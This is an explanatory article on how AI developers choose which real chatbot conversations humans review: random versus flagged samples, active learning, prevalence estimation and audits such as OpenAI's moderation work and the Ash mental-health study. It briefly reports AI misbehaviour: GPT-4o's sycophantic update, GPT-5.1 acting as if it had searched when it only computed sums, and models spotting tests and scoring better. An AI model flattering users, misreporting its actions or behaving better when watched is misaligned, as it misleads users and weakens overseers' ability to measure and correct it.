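# Human review of sampled production conversations at AI developers

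## What is human review of production conversations, and why do developers do it?

In human review of production conversations, the developer of an AI chatbot has people read some of the exchanges users have had with the released product and record a judgement on them. Production conversations are real requests and replies, about a recipe, a contract clause or a marriage, for example, rather than tests that developers write themselves. The reviewers may be employees or outside contractors.

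Several of the largest AI developers have people review production conversations. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* states that reviewers read a subset of chats with the company's Gemini assistant. Smith (2025) reported that contract workers hired through two outside platforms read people's exchanges with Meta's chatbots. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) described a review programme at OpenAI. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

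### The path of one conversation

Suppose a woman asks Gemini whether she can drink alcohol while taking a medicine, and the reply contains a mistake. Google has published enough information to trace most of what may happen next.

Google first stores the chat. It keeps the chat for 18 months by default if her "Keep activity" setting is on, and for 72 hours if it is off. The setting also determines whether Google may pick the chat to improve its models. Statisticians call the set of items that could be picked the sampling frame, and what reviewers learn from a sample applies directly only to that set. At AI companies, the frame leaves out many conversations. OpenAI doesn't use temporary chats, or conversations from people who have opted out, to improve its models. By default, it also excludes everything from business, university and healthcare workspaces and from the interface that software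 developers use. A lawyer's questions would normally be outside the frame if she asked them on her firm's account, but inside it if she used her personal account and hadn't opted out. If she did opt out, only her new conversations would be excluded, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

Developers can select conversations from the sampling frame at random or search for those with a particular property, usually with software. In a random sample, conversations are picked by chance, and each has a known probability of selection. Google refers only to "a subset", without saying how it is selected.

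Before the medicine chat goes to an outside contractor, Google disconnects it from the woman's account. This step, called de-linking, doesn't change the text, so if she typed her sister's telephone number, the number is still there. Removing it requires redaction, a separate step that edits the text. OpenAI uses a filtering model for this and acknowledges that the model can miss sensitive details, as Cox reported.

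The reviewer then reads the exchange, assesses whether the reply was low quality, inaccurate or harmful, and suggests a better one. In this case, the reviewer would presumably mark the reply inaccurate and write the correct warning. Google uses these suggestions to improve its models' answers and keeps the reviewed chat for up to three years. The woman cannot remove it by deleting her history, because the copy is no longer connected to her.

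OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's training process, which shows how a reviewer's judgement can change a model. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce ideal responses, some of them written by people, and a reviewer's corrected answer could serve as one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. People cannot score every response in a training run, so developers commonly train a second model on human ratings and use its predictions instead. A few thousand human ratings can therefore affect replies to a great many users. The size of the effect depends on how heavily that signal is weighted against the others, and OpenAI does not give the weights.

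### Reading to improve and reading to protect

The medicine example is a case of improvement review, in which people rate or correct replies so that later models do better. In safety review, people read conversations to find abuse, danger or breaches of the rules of use. The two kinds of review cover different conversations and produce different records, though they are easy to confuse because both involve a person reading a stranger's chat.

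In Project Lily, the OpenAI programme that Cox described, a contractor reads a user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and rates and critiques several candidate replies. Because the contractor is judging the replies, an ordinary request for help with a wedding speech is suitable material. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes a review that judges the user instead. When the company detects a user who is planning to harm others, it routes the conversation to a small team trained on its usage policies, which decides, among other things, whether there is an imminent threat of serious physical harm. The wedding speech request should reach this team only if an earlier step has made an error.

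So a count of violent plans in the safety team's queue would mostly reflect what the detection software is designed to flag, and would be a poor estimate of how common such plans are among users.

The two kinds of review also cover different sets of conversations. At Google, turning off Keep activity or opening a temporary chat takes a conversation out of improvement review, but the company still uses it to protect itself, its users and the public, with help from human reviewers. OpenAI lists four reasons authorised people may look at content: investigating abuse or a security incident, giving support, handling legal matters, and improving models. The opt-out applies only to the last. A developer may therefore learn nothing from a cautious user's chats through improvement review, though those chats can still be open to safety review.

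The detection software is usually a classifier, a program that scores each conversation for some property, such as self-harm, and flags those above a threshold. It may flag a novelist drafting a murder scene (a false positive) or miss a person who describes a real plan in private slang (a false negative). Lowering the threshold catches more real cases but also produces more false positives.

When a classifier looks for a rare property, false positives tend to outnumber the true cases it finds. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) draws a comparison with a disease that affects one person in 10,000. If a million people take a test that is 99% accurate for both the sick and the healthy, it will flag 99 of the 100 sick people and 9,999 healthy ones. The test's sensitivity, the share of sick people it flags, is 99%, but its positive predictive value, the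 share of flagged people who are sick, is only about 1%. This is one good reason to have people review what a classifier flags, since they can discard the false positives. They can't correct for the cases the classifier misses, because they never see them.

Conversations also reach human reviewers by two smaller routes, one of which is user feedback. When someone who has Google's Keep activity setting off sends feedback about a reply, Google also receives up to 24 hours of their preceding chats, and a trained team reviews them. Because these conversations come from people who cared enough to complain or praise, they are useful for finding faults but a poor basis for estimating how common those faults are.

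The other is the research audit. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) examined 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot from Slingshot AI, the company that employs most of the team. They drew the conversations at random from users who had agreed to share data for research. An LLM judge, a language model prompted to label conversations before or instead of a human reader, flagged those that seemed to involve suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Psychologists then read the conversations that the judge had flagged but Ash's own safety classifier had missed.

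The team also checked the judge by having clinicians, who could not see its labels, read 600 conversations picked at random from the 20,000. The clinicians found six with suicidal or self-harm content. The judge had flagged all six, along with five others that the clinicians considered free of such content, so its positive predictive value was 6 in 11. Its measured sensitivity was 100%, but with only six cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 100%. Stamatis and colleagues also acknowledge that the users who consented may differ from those who did not.

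### Why tests before release do not suffice

Reading production conversations intrudes on users' privacy. Developers can find some faults without doing so, and they run many tests before release using prompts that their own staff invent. But these tests reveal only the faults that staff thought to look for, in roughly the form they imagined.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update had generally done well in the company's prepared tests, and the small number of users who tried it had liked it. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty or good sense. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April, after a few days of watching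 early usage and user feedback. It does not credit human review of sampled chats with the discovery, so the case is better evidence for monitoring real use than for any particular way of doing it. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as a reward signal, and OpenAI believes that these votes, which can favour agreeable answers, probably made the flattery worse. Paid reviewers instructed to mark down flattery could plausibly help correct this.

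Real conversations also differ from invented ones in wording. One Ash user devised a private code of shapes and colours in which black meant thinking intensely about self-harm and red meant being about to do it. When the user later wrote only in the code, Ash's safety classifier did not fire, though the chatbot itself interpreted the code correctly and offered crisis resources. A test writer would be unlikely to invent such a case. Length also matters. OpenAI found that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones, where a model that first pointed to a suicide hotline might, many messages later, give an answer that it should not. The subjects people bring up also change over time. In its account of the sycophancy episode, OpenAI said that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice to a degree it had not seen a year earlier.

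OpenAI researchers have measured the gap. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) compares pre-release results with what happened in ChatGPT afterwards. One of the company's standard tests uses difficult prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the rate of bad replies about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on this test but fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies in production. Across the 13 comparisons in which the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the difficult prompts predicted the direction of change seven times, about as often as chance would. The researchers also cut real conversations off at a user's message and had the new model write the next reply, which predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 comparisons.

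A model may also detect that it is being tested, and if it behaves better as a result, its test scores will be too high. When Williams and colleagues used a detector model to distinguish tests from real traffic, it classified at least 98.9% of the items from every traditional test as tests, compared with about 5% of production conversations. Exam-style questions were among the signs of a test.

Replaying real conversations before release does not fully predict how a model will behave in production either. GPT-5.1 had developed a habit of using its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had searched, which the researchers call calculator hacking. According to their retrospective analysis, a replay would have exposed the habit before release. But for the later GPT-5.4, the replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the rate in production was 35.2, an error that only measurement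 after release could reveal. The researchers attributed most of that error to differences between the replay set-up and the live product.

Samples of ordinary traffic also contain few rare cases. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.01% possible signs of psychosis or mania. On average, only one in 2,000 typical messages would be of the first kind. Developers get round this by filling their tests with hard cases, but the resulting error rates, as OpenAI warns, don't represent ordinary traffic. Even very large samples can miss the rarest failures. A fault that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a one in ten chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

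These arguments support examining real traffic, but they don't by themselves show that people need to read it. Williams and colleagues used a language model to label the roughly 1.3 million production conversations they analysed. The narrower case for human readers is that somebody has to decide what counts as a bad reply, and somebody has to check whether the automated labels are right, as the clinicians did for Ash.

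### How little people read

OpenAI has hired hundreds of contractors for this kind of work, according to Cox, who puts ChatGPT's users at more than 900 million. A workforce of that size could read only a small fraction of what so many people write, so nearly all conversations must go unread by any human reviewer. The sampling rate can't be calculated from these two numbers, because they leave out how much each user writes and how much each contractor reads. OpenAI plans to keep human safety review limited by fully automating detection and sending only serious misuse and critical risks, such as threats to someone's life, to a small team of people.

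Reviewers' time runs short even in a modest project. In the first half of the Ash audit, the team sent psychologists every conversation that the judge had flagged in at least one of four runs and the safety classifier had missed, a total of 276 out of 10,000. The psychologists couldn't sustain that workload, so for the second half the team required flags in at least three of the four runs.

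## How do developers choose which conversations a person reads?

Reviewers can read only a tiny fraction of conversations, so what they find depends heavily on how the developer chooses the sample. Suppose reviewers can read 2,000 of the ten million eligible conversations from one month. The developer could pick conversations at random, search for signs of trouble, or use the ones users complain about, and each method would produce a very different set.

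### Drawing at random

To draw a simple random sample, the developer first removes the conversations it can't use, such as those of people who have opted out. The rest form the sampling frame. Software gives each of them a random number and selects the 2,000 with the lowest numbers. If the frame holds 10 million conversations, each has a one in 5,000 chance of being selected, whatever it contains. The developer then removes the account identifiers from the sample and sends it to the reviewers.

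The developer also has to decide what unit to sample, such as messages or users. Williams and colleagues, the OpenAI researchers who replayed real conversations before release, sampled user messages, giving every eligible message the same chance. Under that rule, a conversation with 40 user messages is 40 times as likely to be sampled as a conversation with one. This suits a team that wants to know what share of replies go wrong. Sampling users is better for finding out what share of people ever get a bad reply, because the heaviest users dominate a sample of messages.

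Small groups barely appear in a simple draw. If 1% of the ten million conversations are in Swahili, reviewers will see about 20 of them. In a stratified draw, the developer splits the frame into groups by language, product or topic, sets a quota for each group and draws at random within it. Developers often have the language and product on record already. Stratifying by topic requires software to label every conversation first, and any labeling errors will put conversations in the wrong group.

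Suppose the developer samples 200 Swahili conversations and 1,800 others, and reviewers find bad replies in 20 of the Swahili conversations (10%) and 36 of the others (2%). The combined rate of 2.8% (56 of 2,000) overestimates the rate for all traffic because the developer deliberately over-sampled Swahili. Weighting each group by its share of all traffic lowers the estimate to about 2.1%. The developer can make this correction only if it knows how likely each conversation was to be picked.

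### Searching for particular cases

When a classifier selects conversations for review, the ones it flags go into a queue. If the queue holds more conversations than reviewers can read, the developer can draw from it at random or make the classifier stricter, as the Ash team did.

Users choose some conversations by giving feedback. When someone presses a thumbs-down button or files a report, the developer collects the reply with some of the surrounding conversation, and a person reads it. A support request to OpenAI can also lead to a person reading the conversation. Feedback can reveal faults that no classifier is designed to detect, but only if users notice them. The woman who received a wrong answer about her medicine would have no reason to complain if she believed it.

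In active learning, software sends reviewers the conversations whose labels should improve a classifier the most. Many classifiers give a score between 0 and 1, which the developer can treat as a probability. A conversation that scores 0.99 almost certainly has the property the classifier detects, so confirming it adds little. Labels are more useful for conversations that score near 0.5, where the classifier is most uncertain. The developer can also train several classifiers and send reviewers the conversations they classify differently, or group similar conversations and take a few from each group so that reviewers don't keep reading the same thing. After reviewers label a batch, the developer retrains the classifier, scores new conversations and picks the next batch.

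### OpenAI's search for rare harms in 2022

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built a moderation classifier to detect sexual, hateful, violent and harassing content and self-harm. OpenAI needed examples from its own traffic because models trained on public datasets did badly on that traffic. Its production prompts were usually much longer than the public examples, many of which came from sites such as Wikipedia and Twitter.

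However, only 0.04% of the user prompts the team sampled included self-harm, and 0.017% included hateful content with threats. At those rates, a person would have to read about 2,500 random prompts to find one that included self-harm and nearly 6,000 to find one with hateful threats.

The team therefore drew a large random sample of prompts, masked personal details and ran its latest classifier on the sample. It then selected prompts for labelling in three ways. It chose some at random, so that part of the data would still resemble ordinary traffic. It chose others at random from the prompts that scored above a threshold in some category, and the rest were the prompts with scores closest to 0.5.

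Before labelling, Markov and colleagues merged the three sets and adjusted them using metadata attached to the prompts, with weights proportional to the square root of the number of samples. This seems to mean that if one kind of prompt was 100 times as common as another in the merged set, it would be only about ten times as common in the final batch. The method is a loose form of stratification that reduces the share of the most common kinds without setting quotas. They don't identify the metadata, so it isn't clear which kinds of prompt gained share.

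To measure the gain over random selection, they also ran the same training procedure twice, once with prompts chosen by active learning and once with prompts chosen at random. Each run started with 6,000 labelled examples from public data. In each of three rounds, the current classifier scored 500,000 production prompts, and the team added about 2,000 of them to the training data. About 40% of the prompts chosen by active learning received at least one undesired label, compared with 3.4% of those chosen at random. The shares by category were as follows.

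| Category | Random draw | Active learning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17.1× |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10.1× |
| Hateful content | 0.17% | 3.09% | 18.2× |
| Hateful content with threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22.3× |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 20.7× |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 17.1× |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 11.7× |
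| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 20.6× |

A batch of 2,000 prompts would include about two self-harm prompts if drawn at random and 37 if chosen by active learning. The classifier trained on the active-learning prompts also improved more in every category than the one trained on random prompts. Markov and colleagues report an improvement of up to tenfold for rare categories.

The gains for the rarest categories are imprecise. Even if the table pools all three rounds, the random draw contained only about 6,000 prompts, of which roughly two (0.03%) were hateful threats. One more or one fewer would have changed the 22-fold gain to about 15 or 45. Small counts may also help explain why self-harm is more than twice as common in this table as in the team's other figure. Still, the gain was at least tenfold in all eight categories, which is good evidence that active learning finds far more harmful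 prompts for the same amount of reading.

But active learning depends on the classifier it is meant to improve. If the classifier scores a message in a private code, like the Ash user's, close to zero, the message will be neither above the threshold nor near 0.5. A reviewer is then likely to see it only if it is drawn at random or the user reports it.

Selecting conversations by classifier score can also make reviewers more likely to see harmless messages that contain certain words. Earlier versions of OpenAI's classifier scored the words "black women" as hateful with high confidence. The team reduced the problem with invented examples but could not eliminate it, and warned that the word "gay" might still raise a text's hate score and the word "her" might raise its sexual score.

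The training data was also weak in languages other than English, which made up only about 5% of the samples, and the team had not rigorously tested the classifier on them. It attributed this to the vast majority of its traffic being in English, but a quota for each language helps when traffic is skewed this way. The team also had not tried deliberately picking dissimilar prompts, because of the computation required.

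Auditors checking the labels faced the same problem of rarity, so for each category they reread ten prompts that labellers had marked as undesired and ten that the classifier scored above 50%. In a random sample, nearly all the prompts would have been harmless ones that everybody labelled correctly, which would have made the agreement rate look excellent.

### How OpenAI gathered prompts for InstructGPT

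To train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022) wanted a wide variety of ordinary requests. Contractors would write good answers to these requests or rank several answers from a model.

OpenAI took prompts from the Playground, a web page where customers could try its models directly, and used nothing from customers who had built the models into products. It chose the Playground because informed consent was easier to get there. Whenever a user switched to an InstructGPT model, a pop-up warned that OpenAI could use the prompts to train future versions. The company also announced this in a Slack channel for developers.

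So ease of consent strongly influenced the pool of prompts that could be sampled, and this affected what the contractors could judge. The team at first asked them to mark potentially harmful answers, but dropped the question because the contractors had to speculate too much about how people would eventually use the answers, especially since the prompts came from people working in the Playground.

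At first, OpenAI had few suitable prompts to sample because people seldom gave plain instructions to the older GPT-3 models. The contractors therefore wrote the first prompts themselves, basing some on the uses people had described when applying for access to OpenAI's models.

Once real prompts were available, the team removed near-duplicates by looking for prompts that began with the same long stretch of text. It also took no more than 200 prompts from any one user ID, a limit that the paper's appendix describes as roughly 200 per organisation. Without these steps, a shop that sent the same product-description template 50,000 times could have made up much of the data. The steps made the data more varied, but it no longer reflected how common each kind of request was.

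The team put all of each user's prompts into just one of the training, validation and test sets, so that a model could not score well merely because it had trained on other prompts from the same user. The team also filtered personal information out of the training prompts. The paper mentions no such filter for the test prompts, although contractors rated answers to those too.

The contractors narrowed the selection further, because Ouyang and colleagues told them to skip any prompt whose purpose was very unclear. The finished data would therefore have under-represented unclear requests, which are presumably common in ordinary use.

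About 40 contractors worked on the project. The set with written answers had around 13,000 training prompts and the set with rankings had 33,000, including some in each that the contractors had written themselves. Another 31,000 prompts, all from users, were used for reinforcement learning without human labels. More than 96% of the dataset was in English. In the ranking set, 45.6% of users' prompts asked the model to generate text, and only 8.4% were chat.

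### What developers disclose today

The fullest recent account of sampling at a large developer is again OpenAI's. Williams and colleagues analysed conversations from four releases of ChatGPT's GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. They left out the opt-outs, temporary chats and business traffic that OpenAI doesn't use for model improvement, as well as OpenAI employees' chats and traffic from the coding tool Codex. They also excluded conversations with file attachments, because their software could not yet process them. A conversation about a tenancy agreement was therefore excluded if the user uploaded the agreement as a file, but not if they pasted its text into the chat. The researchers acknowledge that their rates best represent the traffic that remained after these exclusions.

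However, that account covers a measurement project in which a language model did the labelling, and it doesn't explain how OpenAI picks the conversations that contractors read in Project Lily. OpenAI also describes a method called LASER on its alignment research blog. LASER combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find "high-value data" for safety evaluation. This seems similar to active learning, though such data can be useful in an evaluation without a person reading it.

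The pages that developers write for users are much vaguer. Google refers to "a subset of chats", though it distinguishes between some kinds of material. If Keep activity is on, trained reviewers look at the screenshots that Gemini takes while it operates other apps on a phone. They see some audio recordings, and some videos and shared screens from live conversations, only if the user has turned on a separate setting. Google also mentions reviewing, for safety purposes, suspicious activity and interactions "flagged as problematic", but it doesn't explain what flags them. It keeps information such as language, device type and location with reviewed chats. It could presumably use these details to stratify a sample, but it doesn't say whether it does.

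OpenAI tells users that it may send "select portions" of their content to service providers for annotation and safety work, but doesn't say how it chooses them. According to Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*, only a small number of staff involved in model training can see the chats that users let the company use to improve its models. If a safety classifier flags a conversation, Anthropic may use it to improve its safety models, enforce its rules or do safety research.

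Google, OpenAI and Anthropic do not give a sampling rate, a selection method or a number of reviewers in these explanations. Google did publish a sampling rate for its voice assistant in 2019.

Without more detail, outsiders have to guess. *Black Box Absorption* (2025), a paper about the risk that AI companies absorb their users' ideas, suggests that developers might favor novel and valuable prompts for review because they are useful for training. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't show that any developer selects chats this way.

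If a developer published its sampling rate, users could estimate how likely a reviewer is to read their conversations. At one in 5,000, the rate in the earlier example, a person with 1,000 eligible conversations in a year would have about an 18% chance of having at least one read. An average across all routes would be less informative, because reviewers are much more likely to see conversations from someone who often writes about self-harm than from someone who asks for recipes.

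Developers have a reason to keep the exact triggers for a flag private, because anyone who knew them could word their requests to avoid being flagged. But nobody can evade a random draw by changing what they write, so developers could publish the rate of random sampling without weakening their safety review.

### Whether any rule requires sampling

The most relevant European text is the *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI, which gives developers one way to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", broadly the most advanced ones. Companies that sign the chapter commit to "appropriate post-market monitoring", which means gathering information about a model's abilities and effects after release. A company that runs its own chatbot on the model must also monitor the model there.

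The chapter's examples of how to do this include collecting user feedback, offering anonymous reporting channels, paying people who find faults, watching public forums, and logging inputs and outputs in ways that preserve privacy. None of the examples involves having people read a sample of conversations, and the measure sets no sampling rate. Signatories must take the examples into account but can use other methods. A developer could apparently satisfy this commitment without anyone reading a randomly chosen conversation.

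The chapter does require random samples elsewhere, but they come from tests of models and not from users' conversations. When a signatory reports on a model to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these rules, it must include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, to help others interpret the results independently. The AI Office can ask for more. The monitoring measure does not require a company to tell the public how it samples users' conversations, and signatories publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports only where necessary.

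The code is also voluntary. Developers may demonstrate compliance with the AI Act by other appropriate means, as the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, and the Commission can enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026. A signatory can withdraw at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years, so a later version could be more specific about sampling.

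Some legal duties require a person to read particular conversations. Google states that human review of problems raised in user feedback is in some cases "required by law", though it doesn't name the law. Such a duty begins with a user's report, so a developer could fulfil it without random sampling.

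## What can a random sample show that a flagged sample cannot, and the reverse?

Suppose a developer has a million eligible conversations from one month, and its reviewers have time to read 1,000 of them. The chatbot fails badly in one conversation in 10,000, for example by giving no help to a user in crisis. The month therefore contains 100 such failures, a number the developer is trying to find out.

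### Reading 1,000 conversations at random

A randomly chosen conversation has a 99.99% chance of being free of the failure, so the chance that 1,000 of them are all free of it is about 90% (0.9999 to the power of 1,000). Reviewers therefore have only about a 10% chance of seeing the failure.

If they do see a failure, they will probably overestimate the problem. One failure in 1,000 conversations gives an estimate of 1,000 failures for the month, ten times the real number. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the result, runs from about 25 failures to about 5,600, which is too wide to be much use for planning.

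A random sample of 1,000 conversations works better for common faults. If the chatbot gets a fact wrong in 2% of conversations, reviewers will find about 20 cases, and the interval will run from about 1.2% to 3.1%. That is precise enough for the developer to decide whether the fault deserves attention. Reviewers can also use the same 1,000 conversations to measure every other common fault they can recognise, without building a classifier for each one.

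A random sample can also reveal faults nobody has thought of, since the contents of a conversation don't affect its chance of selection. Any fault that occurs in at least one conversation in 333 has at least a 95% chance of appearing in a sample of 1,000. Rarer faults are less likely to appear. GPT-5.4's calculator hacking, which Williams and colleagues measured at 35.2 cases per 100,000 replies, would have had about a 30% chance of appearing in 1,000 random replies.

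### What it means to find nothing

In the example, the reviewers will most likely find no failures. The developer would still have evidence that the failure rate is not high, because a high rate would probably have produced at least one failure in the sample.

To turn this into a number, let *p* be the true failure rate and *n* the number of conversations in the sample. The chance of finding nothing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper 95% limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

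(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* gives the exact form, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. For a sample of 1,000, the exact limit is 0.299% and the rule gives 0.3%.

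In the invented month, a clean sample of 1,000 is consistent with up to 3,000 failures, thirty times the real number. Lowering that limit to one in 10,000 conversations would take a sample of 30,000 without a failure. But if the true rate is one in 10,000, a sample of that size will contain three failures on average and has only a 5% chance of containing none. A developer can therefore show that a failure is rarer than some limit only if it is much rarer.

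The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every failure in the sample. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, advises asking how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects as well as how many patients it had. If reviewers notice only a share *s* of failures, the limit rises to about 3/(*s* × *n*). *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) used this reasoning to plan how many records of AI tests to check. Ruling out a flaw in more than 5% of records takes about 60 clean records if the checker notices every flaw, 75 if the checker notices 80% of flaws, and 120 if the checker notices half.

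When failures are rare, wrongly marking harmless conversations as failures can distort the results even more than missing real ones. A reviewer who wrongly marks one harmless conversation in 1,000 would, in this example, report about ten false failures for every real one. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest, where a language model labels posts that may break the rules. If 0.1% of the content breaks a rule and the model wrongly marks 0.1% of the rest, about half of the apparent violations are mistakes. Reading every apparent failure a second time removes most of these errors and takes little work, because there are so few to reread.

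### Reading 1,000 flagged conversations

Now suppose the developer has a classifier with a sensitivity of 80%, which also flags 0.5% of everything else (its false-positive rate). It will flag 80 of the 100 failures and about 5,000 of the 999,900 other conversations, which makes a queue of about 5,080. Its positive predictive value is 80 out of 5,080, or 1.6%. The general formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

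If the reviewers draw their 1,000 conversations at random from this queue, they'll find about 16 failures. They would have to read about 160,000 conversations drawn at random from all traffic to find that many. The reviewers can tell from 16 cases whether the failures tend to come late in long conversations, say, or mostly in one language, and the developer can write new tests based on them.

The positive predictive value depends on the traffic as much as on the classifier. If the failure occurred in one conversation in 100, the same classifier would have a positive predictive value of 62%. On a test set in which half the conversations were failures, the value would exceed 99%. A developer could accurately report that figure for the test set even though 98% of the conversations its reviewers read in the real queue would be false alarms.

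### Why the queue alone cannot give prevalence

Sixteen failures in 1,000 flagged conversations imply about 81 in the whole queue, with a 95% interval of roughly 47 to 131. This is a fair estimate for the queue, but to estimate the month's total, the developer also needs to know how many failures the classifier missed.

If a classifier flagged 80% of 100 failures in one month and 8% of 1,000 failures in another, each month's queue would contain 80 failures. If each queue also contained about 5,000 false alarms, reviewers could read every conversation in both and still not be able to tell which month had ten times as many failures.

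The confirmed failures in the flagged queue give only a minimum for how many occurred. Drug regulators treat reports from doctors and patients with similar caution. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises against using the rate of such reports to estimate how common a side effect is, and recommends applying the rule of three to the number of patients studied. Users' complaints online seem to be no better a guide. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the prevalence of rule-breaking content and the number of confirmed user reports.

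Comparing queues over time can mislead as well. If 100 failures occur in each period and an update lowers the classifier's sensitivity from 80% to 60%, the number of failures in the queue will fall from 80 to 60, even though users are no safer.

A sample that mixes random and deliberately chosen conversations has the same weakness if someone simply counts the cases in it. In *RealCompanion*, Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied how often people's messages to an AI companion depend on something outside the current thread. Among 1,169 randomly chosen messages from ten users, 3.4% did. The researchers also picked 364 messages that did, to see how AI systems handled them. Pooling the two sets would have given 26%, nearly eight times the rate in the random set, so they estimated the rate from the random set alone. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational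 Commerce* (2026) reports an even larger gap. Verified sales made up 0.5% of the 59,316 sales conversations in the logs but 42% of the 60 that the researchers selected for scoring, and they warn that the sample's proportions don't reflect the population.

### Combining flagged and unflagged conversations

A developer can get round the problem by reading some conversations from each side of the classifier's threshold and weighting the results. This is a stratified sample of the kind described earlier for Swahili, with the classifier's decision in place of language:

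estimated failures = (number flagged × share of failures among the flagged conversations read) + (number unflagged × share of failures among the unflagged conversations read)

If reviewers read 500 flagged conversations and 500 unflagged ones, each flagged conversation represents about ten in the queue, while each unflagged one represents about 1,990 of the month's nearly 995,000 unflagged conversations.

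The reviewers will find about eight failures among the flagged conversations they read, which implies about 80 in the queue. The 20 failures that the classifier missed are so rare among the unflagged conversations that a sample of 500 has only a 1% chance of including one. In about 99 draws out of 100, the month's estimate is therefore based only on the flagged failures and averages about 80. In the remaining draw, the reviewers find one missed failure, which counts as 1,990 and raises the estimate to about 2,070. The average over many draws is 100, the correct answer, but only because a few very large overestimates offset the missed failures that the other draws leave out.

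Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the unflagged conversations. By the rule of three, finding no failures in 500 of them is still consistent with almost 6,000 missed failures. The standard error of the total, which measures how much the estimate would vary from one draw to another, is about 200. Unflagged conversations account for 98% of the variance, so reading the entire queue would reduce the standard error by only about 1%.

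A simple random sample of 1,000 conversations has a standard error of about 316, so using the classifier does help. A developer that cared only about the total could lower the standard error further, to about 160, by reading about 880 unflagged conversations and 120 flagged ones, but its reviewers would then find only about two failures. A developer that wants examples to learn from should instead spend most of the same reading time on flagged conversations.

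Pinterest's system samples items using their risk scores instead of a yes-or-no flag. It is more likely to select items with higher scores, but every item has some chance. An item that is ten times as likely to be selected counts a tenth as much in the estimate. Dobi and colleagues report that over a year of daily use, this method found 6 to 11 times as many violations for the same amount of labelling as sampling based on views alone. In a simulation with violations in 0.5% of items, it narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%.

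Raising the scores to the fourth power, which made the sampling depend on them much more heavily, produced an interval 2.9 times as wide as the plain scores did. The sample then contained very few low-scoring items, and each one carried a very large weight. Even the well-tuned version typically needs 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, far more than people could supply, so a language model provides them.

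### The audit of Ash

Stamatis and colleagues used both kinds of sample to audit the mental-health chatbot Ash. They wanted to know how often someone who mentioned suicidal thoughts or self-harm got no help. Ash can offer a crisis line or other resources in its reply, and a separate classifier can display a banner with similar information. The researchers counted a failure when a user at risk received neither.

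Half of the 20,000 conversations came from September 2025 and half from December, and each had at least three messages. Two psychologists read every conversation that the LLM judge flagged but the classifier missed, and a third psychologist settled any disagreement.

| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the sample | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Judge runs needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
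| Conversations the judge flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Of these, the classifier also flagged | 300 | 156 |
| Left for psychologists to read | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed risk conversations | 45 | 35 |
| Confirmed, with no crisis resources | 3 | 0 |

The psychologists confirmed 80 risk conversations that the classifier had missed. Ash had offered crisis resources in 77 of them. The three failures all involved self-harm without suicidal intent. In one, the user wrote an ambiguous "SH" at the end. In another, Ash persuaded the user to promise to contact a person but didn't recommend a crisis line until two conversations later. In the third, Ash talked the user down without mentioning any resources, though the user had received them a week earlier and received them again three days later. That user left positive feedback saying that the urge had passed, so a search through complaints would not have found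 the case.

Clinicians read 600 random conversations without seeing the software's labels and found six risk conversations. Ash had offered crisis resources in all six. The 344 conversations that software had flagged included 80 risk conversations and three failures.

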